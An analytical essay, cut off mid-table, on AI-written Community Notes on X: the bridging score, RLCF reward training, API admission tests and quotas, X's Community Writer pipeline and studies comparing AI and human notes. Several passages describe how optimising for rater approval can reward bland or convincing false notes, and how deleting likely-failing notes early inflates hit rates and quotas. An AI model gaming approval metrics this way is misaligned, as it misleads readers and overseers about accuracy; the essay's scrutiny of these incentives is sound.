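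The penalty matters a great deal when only one side has rated a note. Suppose ten raters, all at $+1$, give Note C an average of 0.95. That is 0.75 above $\mu$, but we can't tell from the ratings whether the note is good or merely pleases that side. Both explanations fit equally well, so the algorithm picks the split with the smallest penalty, an $i_n$ of about 0.125 and an $f_n$ of about 0.625. In effect, it treats a note as partisan until the other side rates it. *Community Notes by X* quotes the original designers, who preferred to miss good notes rather than show bad ones.

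Note C would be undecided. X gives notes one of three statuses: Currently Rated Helpful (shown), Currently Rated Not Helpful (rejected) and Needs More Ratings (undecided). A note can collect dozens of mostly positive ratings from one side and stay undecided, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Other notes are undecided because hardly anyone has looked at them. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to be shown and five to be rejected, and 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten. So a developer who treats "undecided" as a failure teaches the model to avoid both notes that divide people and notes on posts that few people see.

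### How good a target is the score?

No true labels exist for note quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that any attempt to assign them would draw criticism from one or both political camps. The helpfulness score has to serve as the label instead, and a model trained on it will learn its quirks along with whatever it measures well.

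The algorithm gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones. It subtracts leniency and viewpoint from each rating, and $i_n$ is roughly the unweighted average of what remains. New raters may even get too much influence, because the penalty keeps their estimated viewpoints near zero at first and the algorithm relies heavily on raters who appear neutral. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose adjusted ratings track the consensus on quality. In their tests on notes with many ratings, this reached the same accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings, though they had to measure accuracy as agreement with the system's own later estimates.

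X already ties a rater's standing to consensus in another way. Since September 2022, contributors have had a Rating Impact score, which rises when their rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that this may push people to vote with the expected majority. The algorithm also fits its formula twice, and before the second round it drops raters whose earlier votes matched the outcome too rarely. A volunteer who wants to write notes therefore has some reason to predict whether a note will pass instead of judging whether it is right. If many do so, the score partly measures what raters expect other raters to approve.

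The single scale of viewpoints causes a different problem, because two people can vote for the same party and still disagree about whether to trust a public health agency. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions. The second scale improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X had shown 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unshown notes may have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should show them. The one-scale model scores a note that divides raters by trust as mildly partisan and not very helpful, so a model trained on this score can't distinguish a badly written note about vaccines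 from a good one that people who distrust health agencies dislike.

A note's score can also change after the note is displayed. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that X later stopped displaying 30.2% of them. Displayed notes attract more raters. Those who share the note writer's views add support, while those with opposing views add negative ratings. A developer who counted each note as a success when it was first displayed would have included more than 13,000 that raters later brought down.

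### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

In June 2025 Li and colleagues proposed turning the helpfulness score into a reward signal. RLCF adapts the usual training on human ratings in three steps:

1. Train a reward model to predict how different kinds of user would rate a draft note.
2. Combine the predicted ratings into an expected $i_n$.
3. Train the note-writing model to produce drafts with a high expected $i_n$.

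In the earlier example, if the reward model predicts an average of 0.8 from one side and 0.5 from the other, the expected $i_n$ is $0.65 - 0.2 = 0.45$, and the draft earns a reward of 0.45. Li and colleagues have the reward model predict each group's ratings first, rather than the final score directly. This lets a developer see where the groups disagree and which one would rate a draft poorly.

As with any reward model, predictions replace real ratings for most drafts, so the "community" in the training loop is mostly simulated. The reward model is least reliable for drafts unlike the notes it was trained on. Li and colleagues raise a related worry about the bridging algorithm, which X calibrated on notes written by people. They suggest it may need adjusting so that a model's polished style does not count for too much.

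Li and colleagues leave open which kinds of user the reward model should represent, and the work on institutional trust suggests that "left" and "right" would be too few. (The name has since acquired a second meaning. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses RLCF for a method that trains a model on citations of scientific papers.)

### Why the reward favours bland notes

Two drafts might respond to a post that misquotes a crime statistic. The first states that the figure is false and gives the correct one. The second states that crime figures depend on the source and links to the official data.

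| | Predicted average, one side | Predicted average, other side | Expected $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Mild remark | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Training on expected $i_n$ favours the mild remark, although a reader learns less from it. The difference is small, but it recurs across thousands of posts, and each time the model becomes a little more likely to write something mild. Eventually it rarely produces the plain corrections whose ratings might have shown that another approach works better. Li and colleagues expect a naive version of RLCF to settle quickly on a safe, bland style for this reason.

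Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style, or that frame or research the question differently, with volunteers' notes as examples to learn from. In the table, a novelty bonus of 0.03 would put the plain correction ahead. But that draft would earn the bonus only if plain speaking had become unusual, and an invented detail can be as novel as a good argument. They give neither a formula for novelty nor a weight for the bonus, which would have no effect if it were too small and would reward the model for being odd if it were too large.

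### How X admits AI writers

Developers connect their models to Community Notes through the AI Note Writer API, which lets a program fetch posts, check a draft, submit or delete a note, and look up its ratings. X's developer guide limits a note to 280 characters, requires a link to a source, and describes a test mode in which the public can't see the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first AI writer entered the live system on 2 September 2025, two months after X opened the programme. Its authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok language models.

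A new AI writer has to pass three automatic tests on its 50 most recent notes before raters see any of its work:

- At least 95% of the notes must have links that open.
- A classifier must find at least 98% of them free of harassment and abuse.
- Enough of them must do well on ClaimOpinion, a small model that predicts whether raters will find that a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

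The three tests keep out spam and obvious junk, and raters judge the notes that pass. None of the tests measures whether a note is true or whether its source supports it, so a false note with a working link and a neutral tone could pass all three.

Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active when Miller and colleagues counted. Of the 33 that did not publish, only five failed on ClaimOpinion. The other 28 dropped out on their own, either before submitting 50 notes or after passing.

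Admitted writers then face a daily quota, which depends on their *hit rate*: shown notes minus rejected notes, divided by all notes submitted.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

A new writer may submit ten notes a day, but a writer with eight rejections in the last ten verdicts may submit only two. The quota also can't grow beyond five times the writer's recent daily average. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% of those by human writers are shown and 9.0% are rejected, which gives a hit rate (shown minus rejected) of 1.4%. A bot with that record would be limited to the minimum of five notes a day.

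The hit rate also affects which posts a writer can fetch. X sorts posts into four feeds by how strongly users have signalled that something is wrong, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok in a reply whether the post is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day and is open to all AI writers. The largest has about 24,400 a day and is open only to writers with at least 100 more notes shown than rejected in the past 90 days. Successful writers can also start earlier, because posts reach the largest feed at a median age of about three hours, compared with ten for the smallest.

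This is a kind of second training signal, aimed at developers. A bot that raters like gets more posts, gets them earlier and can write more about them. The quota protects volunteers from a flood of poor drafts, which Li and colleagues had worried about, without anybody at X having to judge each note. But it rewards the same thing as RLCF, so a developer who gives up some approval for accuracy loses reach.

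### The Community Writer

The largest user of the API is X's own bot, the Community Writer, which runs under several accounts and has to pass the same tests and keep to the same quotas as everyone else. In May, Indicator described the people behind the leading bots as hobbyists and researchers. By October, DiResta (2026) was reporting in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated the system. If so, control of the drafts is even more concentrated than the number of accounts suggested.

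The Community Writer first chooses posts using its Notable Post Model, which predicts whether a post will end up with a shown note from anyone. The model uses the post's text, its engagement so far, and the author's following and history of earlier notes. In the largest feed it keeps only 17% of posts. This saves a great deal of work, but it also discards about a quarter of the posts in that feed on which a volunteer's note succeeded.

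Two language models then research each remaining post, and each writes up to three drafts. One is Grok 4.20, a general model with a long prompt that explains what makes a good note. The other is CN Grok, a version of Grok that the team trained further on Community Notes data. Its prompt is short, because the training is supposed to have taught it how to write notes, and includes the sources that users most often suggested when they asked for a note. Either model may decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading or there aren't good sources. ClaimOpinion picks each model's best draft.

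Other models then reject weak drafts. The Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained Grok, predicts whether raters will approve the note. The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the writer's last 100 shown notes and last 100 failures, and blocks drafts that repeat a recognisable mistake. The Screenshot Rejector comes closest to checking facts. It receives images of the post and the cited pages, and if a note says that a photograph is from an earlier event, the source has to contain exactly that photograph. A draft that fails gets three more attempts, and it must pass all of them.

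The effect is easiest to see in the largest feed, over four weeks in June 2026:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 |
| With a draft note | 76,787 |
| With a note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| With a shown note | 946 |

For about 88% of the posts that had drafts, models screened out the drafts before any person saw them. Raters then approved a note on roughly one in ten of the remaining posts. People still decide what X shows, as Li and colleagues wanted, but they choose from drafts that models have selected by predicting their votes.

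The last component, the Deletion Model, runs during voting. It is a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns counts into a probability. Every 60 seconds it uses the ratings so far, grouped by whether they came from the left, middle or right of the viewpoint scale, to estimate the chance that the note will ever be shown. If the chance is low, the Community Writer deletes the note. This normally requires at least five ratings, but three are enough when the model is very confident. The estimates improve as ratings come in. If an earlier note on a post has not succeeded, the Community Writer may try again after one hour and after three hours, provided that another model classifies the new version as different enough.

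When the Deletion Model deletes a note after three ratings, the final decision rests on three volunteers' ratings and a formula. None of the volunteers knew that their rating would settle the matter. If the note was accurate, deleting it was an overcorrection. Miller and colleagues test the model against notes' final status, so they count the deletion of an accurate note as correct if raters would never have approved it.

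### What X has disclosed about the training

Much of this is public. X has released the Community Writer's code, including the full prompts and the training code for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model. Anyone can also download the ratings and the bridging algorithm and recalculate the scores.

The published description of CN Grok is much less detailed. It states that the training used information about what people had found helpful, so that the model would write notes people find helpful. It doesn't specify whether that meant reinforcement learning or imitation of successful notes. If it was reinforcement learning, the description doesn't specify whether the reward was the helpfulness score, the final status or something else, whether a reward model simulated different groups of raters, or whether the model was rewarded for novelty. It also omits the amount of data. From this description,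 CN Grok may be the first working case of RLCF, or it may be a model trained by a more ordinary method on the same data.

Comparing CN Grok with ordinary Grok would show whether the special training helped. The team could have made this comparison because, when both models produced an acceptable draft, the Community Writer was allowed to submit both notes on a random 10% of posts. Normally it submits only CN Grok's. Miller and colleagues do not report how the two models performed.

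Outside developers would find it hard to run the experiment. X forbids them to use its API or content to train a foundation or frontier model. They also have less access to posts when researching a claim. Both of the Community Writer's models can search all public posts on X. DiResta, who built a bot for election rumours, would have to pay for that access and often can't retrieve an official's statement that any human user could read.

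### The results for June 2026

The team froze the system from 2 to 29 June 2026 to measure it. During that time, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of all shown notes. Its notes received 22% of the ratings, and its shown notes received 55% of all views of shown notes. Of the ratings given to its notes, 29% went to notes that X showed, compared with 17% for human "top writers", the 3.5% of active human writers with the best records.

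By these figures, the Community Writer needed only about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as all other writers combined. R Street Institute, which has no part in running the system, found that AI writers in general also needed fewer ratings than people between September 2025 and March 2026, with 304 per shown note compared with 908. AI writers appear to save volunteers' time, which is the scarcest resource in Community Notes.

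Part of it, however, comes from deletion and doesn't reflect how good the notes are. For example, if one of ten notes succeeds and is shown, collecting 30 ratings, while the other nine fail and collect ten each, the shown note receives 25% of the ratings (30 of 120). If six of the failed notes are instead deleted after three ratings each, that share rises to 38% (30 of 78), even though the notes are the same.

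Early deletion also lowers the rejection rate, because a deleted note can't be rejected. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and count deleted and rejected notes together as "low quality". They estimate what would have happened if the same model had deleted other writers' notes too.

X's quota formula also rewards deletion. A bot with 100 notes, of which 15 are shown and 10 rejected, has a hit rate of 5%, which allows it 15 notes a day. If it deletes those ten notes before the verdict, they still count as submissions but not as rejections. Its hit rate becomes 15%, and its allowance can grow to 200 notes a day. Early deletion spares raters some work at first, but the larger allowance lets the bot send them far more drafts.

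Some of the new notes appear to fill gaps. Among posts with a shown note, 42% had no proposed note from a person and 30% had none from an AI writer. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that volunteers saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but on others volunteers may never have thought of writing a note, or may have found that a bot had already written one. The Community Writer had the earliest surviving note on 60% of the posts where both it and someone else wrote one. R Street Institute has so far found no clear sign that volunteers were giving up, since they wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout its study.

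All of these results measure raters' approval. The model that picks posts, the writer, most of the rejectors and the Deletion Model were all trained on what raters had approved before, and success in June again meant raters' approval. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research on the accuracy of Community Notes, but they did not have the Community Writer's notes fact-checked, so a false note that both sides liked would have raised the writer's score.

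The opposite mistake is harder to see because no note is shown. In the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, influencers claimed that the ballot count was rigged. State officials, the Associated Press and fact-checkers disputed the claim, and both people and bots submitted notes, but none got through the rating process, DiResta reports. In the Notable Post Model's training data, such a post counts as one without a shown note. The more of these cases the model learns from, the more likely it is to skip similar rumours, and then there is no draft to rate.

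Miller and colleagues also have a stake in the outcome. Their team runs Community Notes, sets the quotas and operates the bot that does best under them. Because the ratings are public, outsiders can recount the main figures, which are unlikely to be wrong. The comparison with rival bots deserves more caution. The Community Writer had a higher share of shown notes than the other AI writers combined, but the difference was modestly significant (p = 0.037), and the team did not adjust for how much each bot cost to run or which feeds it used.

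## Do ratings and suggestions improve AI-written notes?

The June figures compare the Community Writer with other writers, so they can't show whether feedback improved it. X's *collaborative notes* feature comes closer to a before-and-after test, because a model drafts a note and rewrites it as contributors rate and comment on it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every such note up to 5 May 2026, with 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

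### How a draft becomes a revision

X launched the feature in February 2026. It promised that the system would adopt a new version only if it was a meaningful improvement, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). De and colleagues describe the cycle:

1. A contributor with a strong record of helpful notes requests a note on a post. Grok reads the post, the replies, any images or video and any existing notes, then checks sources and writes a draft.
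2. Automatic checks reject drafts that are not in English, contain spam, read oddly or score low on a model's estimate of accuracy. Grok can retry up to ten times.
3. Contributors rate the draft and may add a written suggestion. After five ratings, the bridging algorithm can score it.
4. The system considers whether the story has changed, which suggestions to adopt and whether a new version would differ enough to be worth publishing. It replaces a rejected note fairly readily but needs a strong reason to touch a shown one.
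5. The new version enters Community Notes as a separate note and starts collecting ratings from zero. The text locks after two weeks without a change.

Most of the feedback consists of votes. Contributors wrote only about 10,600 suggestions, or one per post on average. About 40% of the suggestions disputed something in the note, and 16% asked for more context or supplied it. Another 21% concerned Community Notes policy, often just saying that the post needed no note. The rest mostly criticised sources, offered opinions, objected to AI-written notes or proposed wording changes. Nearly half the suggestions contained nothing a reader could check, but some were very useful, such as one that gave the true date of a video and named the person who made it.

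The system adopted 37.7% of complaints about sources and 31.3% of wording edits, but only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of opinions. It seems reasonably good at ignoring abuse. These figures come from Grok, which compared the old and new versions using a prompt from X's own code and answered "no" in unclear cases. A match doesn't prove that the suggestion caused the change, since a model that researches the post again might catch a wrong date on its own.

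The people giving this feedback are mostly experienced raters. They had cast an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated ordinary notes in the same period, and 83% had earned the right to write notes themselves. They were also more politically polarised. A model trained on their feedback learns from a small and unusual part of the community.

### Does a higher score mean a better note?

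De and colleagues found that both the last version and the best version of a collaborative note had significantly higher helpfulness scores than the first. They show the size of the gain only in a chart. They conclude that human feedback improves the notes' quality, but several features of the data would produce a gain in scores even if the revisions had no effect on quality.

The comparison with the best version is the weakest evidence. "Best" means highest-scoring, and the first version is one of the candidates, so the difference can never be negative. If three versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest score would exceed the first version's by about 0.085 on average.

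Comparing the first version with the last avoids this problem but can still overstate the improvement. The system is more likely to rewrite a note that scored badly, and some notes score badly because they happened to be shown to unfriendly raters. Suppose every version deserves a score of 0.25, but luck puts half of the scores at 0.15 and half at 0.35. If the system rewrites each low-scoring note once, those notes go from 0.15 to an average of 0.25, a gain of 0.10 with no improvement in the writing. If it keeps rewriting each one until it gets a high score, every rewritten note ends at 0.35 and the apparent gain doubles to 0.20.

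In a regression on changes in score between consecutive versions, the coefficient on the earlier score was −0.67. So if one note starts 0.10 below an otherwise similar note, its predicted score after revision is only 0.033 lower. De and colleagues explain that weaker notes have more room to improve. That is probably part of the reason, but chance variation in the first score would produce the same pattern. Chance variation could also help explain why notes with seven or more versions gained more than notes with two or three, because a low first score makes a long series of revisions more likely.

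The regressions control for the earlier score and give some idea of which suggestions are associated with larger gains. Revisions that adopted a challenge to the note's claims gained about 0.085 more than others, which is a lot when a note needs a score of 0.40 to appear. Edits to wording (0.081) and comments on policy (0.086) were associated with similar gains. Suggestions from prolific raters were associated with slightly larger gains, and those from politically extreme raters with slightly smaller ones. Complaints about sources, which the system adopted most often, had no statistically significant association with improvement.

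But these regressions include only 285 revisions, around 3% of the total if each post has a single chain of versions, which would make about 8,500 revisions. To be included, a revision and the version before it both needed enough ratings to get a score, and the revision had to adopt at least one suggestion. Because of this second condition, the regressions can't compare revisions that used human suggestions with revisions that Grok made without them, which is the comparison that matters most here. A second attempt might be better simply because more facts had come out by then.

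The raters also change from one version of a note to the next. Among posts with at least two versions, only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second, and only 21.7% remained by the fifth. The bridging algorithm's adjustments for leniency and viewpoint help, especially with veteran raters, whose habits it can estimate well. But it can't adjust for people who disliked the first draft and lost interest, or for people who came back because X told them it had accepted their suggestion. De and colleagues propose using people who rate several versions to calibrate the scores of later versions. Ratings from these people would also give a fairer test of whether the text had improved.

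Another bias may make the gain look smaller than it is. The algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so if later versions attract fewer raters, their scores understate their quality. Some of the measured gain is probably real, since changes such as correcting a wrong date presumably improve some notes. We don't know how much of the gain is real, or how much of the real gain came from people.

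### Few collaborative notes reach readers

Revisions have rarely been enough to get a note shown. X showed 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written notes from the same period. Collaborative notes did worse in every topic De and colleagues examined, and those that received a verdict took longer to get one.

Counting versions separately could explain only a small part of the gap. It lowers the success rate because a note with five versions has at least four that X isn't showing. But if 1.8% of all 19,146 versions succeeded, and no two of them were on the same post, about 345 of the 10,600 posts had a shown collaborative note, which is still only 3.3%.

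A shortage of raters better explains why most collaborative notes don't appear. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. A note needs about ten ratings to appear, so most collaborative notes had almost no chance, however good the text was. Revision makes the shortage worse because each new version needs ratings again. A suggestion that improves the wording can still delay the note or keep it from appearing. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward and asking previous raters to return.

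The feature may still be useful where nobody else is writing notes. On 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note, no person or other AI writer had proposed one. De and colleagues see this as a sign that the feature extends coverage, though they leave open whether these posts were harder or just attracted a different kind of effort. Some may not have needed a note. The experienced contributor who requested the draft might also have written a note without the feature, in which case it only replaced a human note. Among the few posts where X showed a collaborative note, 65.9% had no other shown note, and the feature probably did add something for readers of those posts.

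### An AI writer and volunteers on the same posts

Ordinary AI notes get far more ratings, which makes them easier to compare with human notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own bot on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Both had worked on the original RLCF proposal, as had De. The bot wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. The two sets received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people, who could see which notes were AI-written.

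Li and Bakker divided the raters into three groups by their position on the bridging algorithm's viewpoint scale. They calculated the share of helpful and unhelpful ratings for each note and then averaged across notes:

| Raters | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: unhelpful | Human notes: unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
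| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes on average. This held when Li and Bakker kept only the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, so the preference isn't just a result of the bot finding easier posts.

The lead shrinks towards the extremes, however. Li and Bakker fitted a model in which an AI note's advantage, on a rating scale from 0 to 1, depends on the rater's viewpoint $f$, with negative values on the left:

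$$\text{advantage} = 0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

The AI note leads by about 0.10 both at the centre and at $f = -0.5$, but by only 0.01 at $f = 0.5$. Beyond about 0.55, the formula predicts that raters prefer the human note. The AI note leads in each broad group of raters, but not among everyone in the group.

The bot did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find. It had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which it lacked the tools to detect.

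### What happens when the same people judge both

An average over all ratings can mislead if AI and human notes attract different raters. Li and Bakker therefore kept only the ratings from people who had judged every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes, and reran the scoring algorithm. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, with an estimated difference of 0.019 after controlling for which post each note was on. The scores are low partly because each note had only about eight ratings, and the algorithm's penalty has more effect when there are few ratings.

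The gap of 0.019 is statistically significant but small. It would rarely be enough to move a note past the 0.40 threshold, and 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have qualified for display, which is not a significant difference. Li and Bakker also don't know which note people read first. A rater who learns the facts from one note may find the next one redundant, or easier to believe.

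Other comparisons suggest that the AI notes' lead is modest. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating in 71% of comparisons, preferred the AI note in 15.8%, and preferred the human note in 13.2%. Li and Bakker also paired each AI note with each human note on the same post and compared their full helpfulness scores, using all the available ratings. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of these pairs, but this figure gives more weight to posts with several human notes. When every post counted equally, the AI note scored higher only 46.4% of the time, and the average difference in scores was about zero.

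In the tags they attached to their votes, raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes and called them argumentative or speculative less often. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect at similar rates. But among ratings that allowed a complaint, raters said the post needed no note in 36.6% of those on AI notes, compared with 25.7% of those on human notes. The bot sometimes mistook a joke or an opinion for a factual claim.

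When raters mark a note "note not needed," such as one that corrects a joke, the useful response is to withdraw it. A system that revises its drafts can't fix such a note by improving the wording.

### Why the shown rates disagree

Besides ratings, Li and Bakker measured how often X showed the notes. X showed 13.07% of their bot's notes and 18.02% of the human notes. R Street Institute found the opposite pattern across all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

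The human rate is twice as high in Li and Bakker's data as in R Street's, so the choice of posts must matter a great deal. Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts where their bot had also written one. Users had already flagged those posts, and the bot had found enough evidence to write a note. It skipped 29% of the posts it retrieved because they didn't seem to need a note and another 7% for lack of evidence. R Street's human average covers notes on all posts, including obscure ones that few raters see.

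An invented example shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose that X shows 18% of human notes and 13% of AI notes on well-documented posts, and 8% of human notes on other posts. AI writers write only on the well-documented posts, while volunteers write just a tenth of their notes there. The overall human rate is then 9%, so the AI writers appear to be ahead even though they trail on the only posts where both write. R Street found that AI notes led in every topic, but the same reversal could occur within a topic, because posts on the same topic also differ in how easy they are to correct.

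Li and Bakker's bot has a rate of 13.07%, which is below the human average on the same posts but above the individual rates of 84.7% of human writers. The two comparisons differ because the individual rates cover all the posts that each person chose.

The human totals also include notes that say the post is *not* misleading, which make up about 18% of human notes. All AI notes label the post as misleading, because X's API offers no other option. If X shows the "not misleading" notes less often, they lower the human average for a reason unrelated to how well people write corrections.

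Timing explains much of why X showed AI notes less often than human notes in Li and Bakker's raw figures. Their bot had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while volunteers could write at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51. In the small set of notes written within half an hour of each other on the same post, X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 20.7% of the human notes.

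Li and Bakker also compared notes with at least 30 ratings, and again the gap disappeared. This check is less convincing than it looks because the cut-off mostly removed notes that had failed, and it removed more of them from the AI side. It excluded 934 AI notes, of which X had shown 21, and 474 human notes, of which X had shown eight. Some of those notes may have failed because few people saw them, but others may have had few ratings because people saw them and didn't care to vote.

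The rates side by side:

| Notes counted | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| All notes except collaborative ones, February to May 2026 (De and colleagues) | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Posts where one bot wrote (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| The same posts, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
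| The same posts, notes written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |
| Decided notes only (R Street Institute) | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The last row gives what R Street calls the verdict success rate, which is the number of shown notes divided by the total of shown and rejected notes. It excludes undecided notes so that a shortage of raters doesn't count against the writer. But only about 20% of the AI notes and 13% of the human notes had reached a verdict, so the measure leaves out most of what both groups wrote. It also leaves out notes that many people rated but that divided them politically, which are failures for a system meant to bridge political divisions.

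Using this measure, R Street estimates that with more ratings, X would show 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes that too few people had reviewed, roughly doubling the number of AI notes on display. The estimate assumes that these notes are as good as the ones that got a verdict. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors can skip notes they don't find helpful, so a lack of ratings may itself be a mild sign of disapproval.

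Deleting notes early raises the verdict success rate as well as the hit rate. A bot with 18 notes shown and eight rejected has a verdict success rate of 69%, which rises to 90% if it deletes six of the eight in time. It is unclear how much the Community Writer's deletions affected R Street's data, which end in March.

These comparisons suggest that a good AI writer is about as likely as a volunteer to get a note shown when both write on the same post at the same time. Raters like its notes slightly more and reject them less often. The two-to-one lead in R Street's totals accurately describes what X shows, but a large part of it probably reflects which posts AI writers choose.

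### High ratings without training on ratings

None of this shows that feedback made AI notes better. Li and Bakker's bot is a useful case because they describe how it worked. Grok-4-fast did the research, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and then wrote it. The bot's inputs did not include other notes or their ratings, and Li and Bakker do not report training either model on Community Notes data. Li and Bakker spent about a month reading the bot's output and adjusting the process, for example by instructing it to look for sources from across the political spectrum and to check whether other users had taken a post as a joke.

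The bot used past ratings only to filter its notes. Before submitting a note, it ran the draft through ClaimOpinion, X's small model for predicting how raters will respond. The drafts themselves came from general-purpose models with careful instructions, and raters liked them a little more than human notes. RLCF is therefore not needed to explain a lead of this size over volunteers.

R Street describes another way feedback can help. One developer found that the first version of his bot wrote far too many poor notes, and he improved it by adding a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions. This kind of human feedback, in which a person notices a pattern in the failures and changes the program, may help more than thousands of votes, but it doesn't show that training on the votes would have worked.

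R Street's monthly figures are also inconclusive. Between October and February, the share of AI notes that X showed stayed between 17.5% and 20.2%. One might expect that share to rise if ratings were steadily improving the AI writers. But the number of AI notes grew greatly over those months, and the writers may have been moving to harder posts, which would hide any improvement.

The AI totals probably also mix different kinds of writer. If some of the X-run accounts that DiResta describes were already active in the period R Street studied, R Street's average may combine a model trained on Community Notes data with bots like Li and Bakker's. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of shown notes, which also covers all kinds of writer, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, but more drafts and better choice of posts could explain that rise without any training on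 ratings.

### The experiment that would settle it

X could test whether ratings improve AI-written notes by training one copy of a model on community ratings and leaving another copy unchanged. Both would get the same prompt, search tools and filters. X would assign each post at random to one copy, submit a single note from that copy and leave it up until it had a fixed number of ratings. A third copy, trained on the text of past notes but not on their ratings, would show whether the ratings add anything beyond practice in the format.

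A fifth of the Community Writer's posts for one month could be enough to compare a trained copy with an untrained one. Suppose X shows 10% of the untrained copy's notes and 12% of the trained copy's. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 3,800 posts per copy, and the Community Writer submitted notes on nearly 39,000 posts in four weeks of June.

X may already have data for a similar test, because the Community Writer could submit notes by both CN Grok and the ordinary Grok 4.20 on a random 10% of posts. But X does not appear to have published the results.

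The result would be useful, but it would not fully isolate the effect of the training. The two models use different prompts, which might explain a difference between them. Both notes must also pass a filter that predicts raters' approval. If the training mainly helps CN Grok avoid bad notes, the filter would remove much of Grok 4.20's disadvantage before anyone rated the notes. And because both notes appear on the same post, seeing one may affect how people rate the other.

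Written suggestions need their own test. Grok would see the suggestions for a random half of the notes due for revision, and would research the post again without them for the other half. New raters who had seen neither version would then judge the old and new texts in random order. This would separate the value of the suggestions from that of a second attempt, and it would remove the effect of starting with notes that were rated poorly by chance.

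Miller and colleagues say they are working on a forum for comparing AI writing methods directly. Unless the forum also checks notes against independent evidence, it will measure only how much raters like the notes.

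## Do raters approve what is accurate?

The results so far, including the gains in helpfulness scores that De and colleagues found, measure approval. Approval is a good enough measure if raters approve true notes and little else. If they also approve false notes, a model trained on their ratings can learn to write what they approve even when it is false.

Let $p$ be the share of a model's drafts that are true. Raters approve a share $a_T$ of the true drafts and a share $a_F$ of the false ones. The overall approval rate is then

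$$A = p\,a_T + (1-p)\,a_F$$

Training pushes $A$ up, which it can do by making more drafts true, making the true ones clearer or making the false ones more convincing. An extra approval earns the same reward however it is gained, so training tends to favor whichever change is easiest. When the evidence needed for a true note is missing or hard to find, the model can still write a confident sentence.

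Here is an invented example in which training improves the writing but not the research:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are true | 90% | 90% |
| True drafts that raters approve | 10% | 12% |
| False drafts that raters approve | 5% | 10% |
| All drafts that raters approve | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| False notes among the approved ones | 5.3% | 8.5% |

A developer who tracks approval sees an improvement of almost a quarter, but the drafts are no more accurate than before, and a larger share of the notes readers see are false.

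### Three ways a rating system can fail

Raters can approve a false note, reject a true one, or fail to agree on a note that readers need. If a model wrote the note, approving it when it is false is undercorrection, and rejecting it when it is true is usually overcorrection. Readers don't see a note that raters fail to agree on, just as they don't see a rejected one.

A note can be accurate and still deserve rejection. R Street Institute looked at examples of AI notes that raters had rejected and found that they were often accurate but missed the point of the post. One correctly explained the origin of a meme character, but the post was only a joke. Another established that a public figure had been at a conference in Germany, although the post was about what was discussed there. Anyone assessing raters therefore has to check whether the post needed a note as well as whether the note was true.

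| | False note | True note that readers need | True note that nobody needs |
|---|---|---|---|
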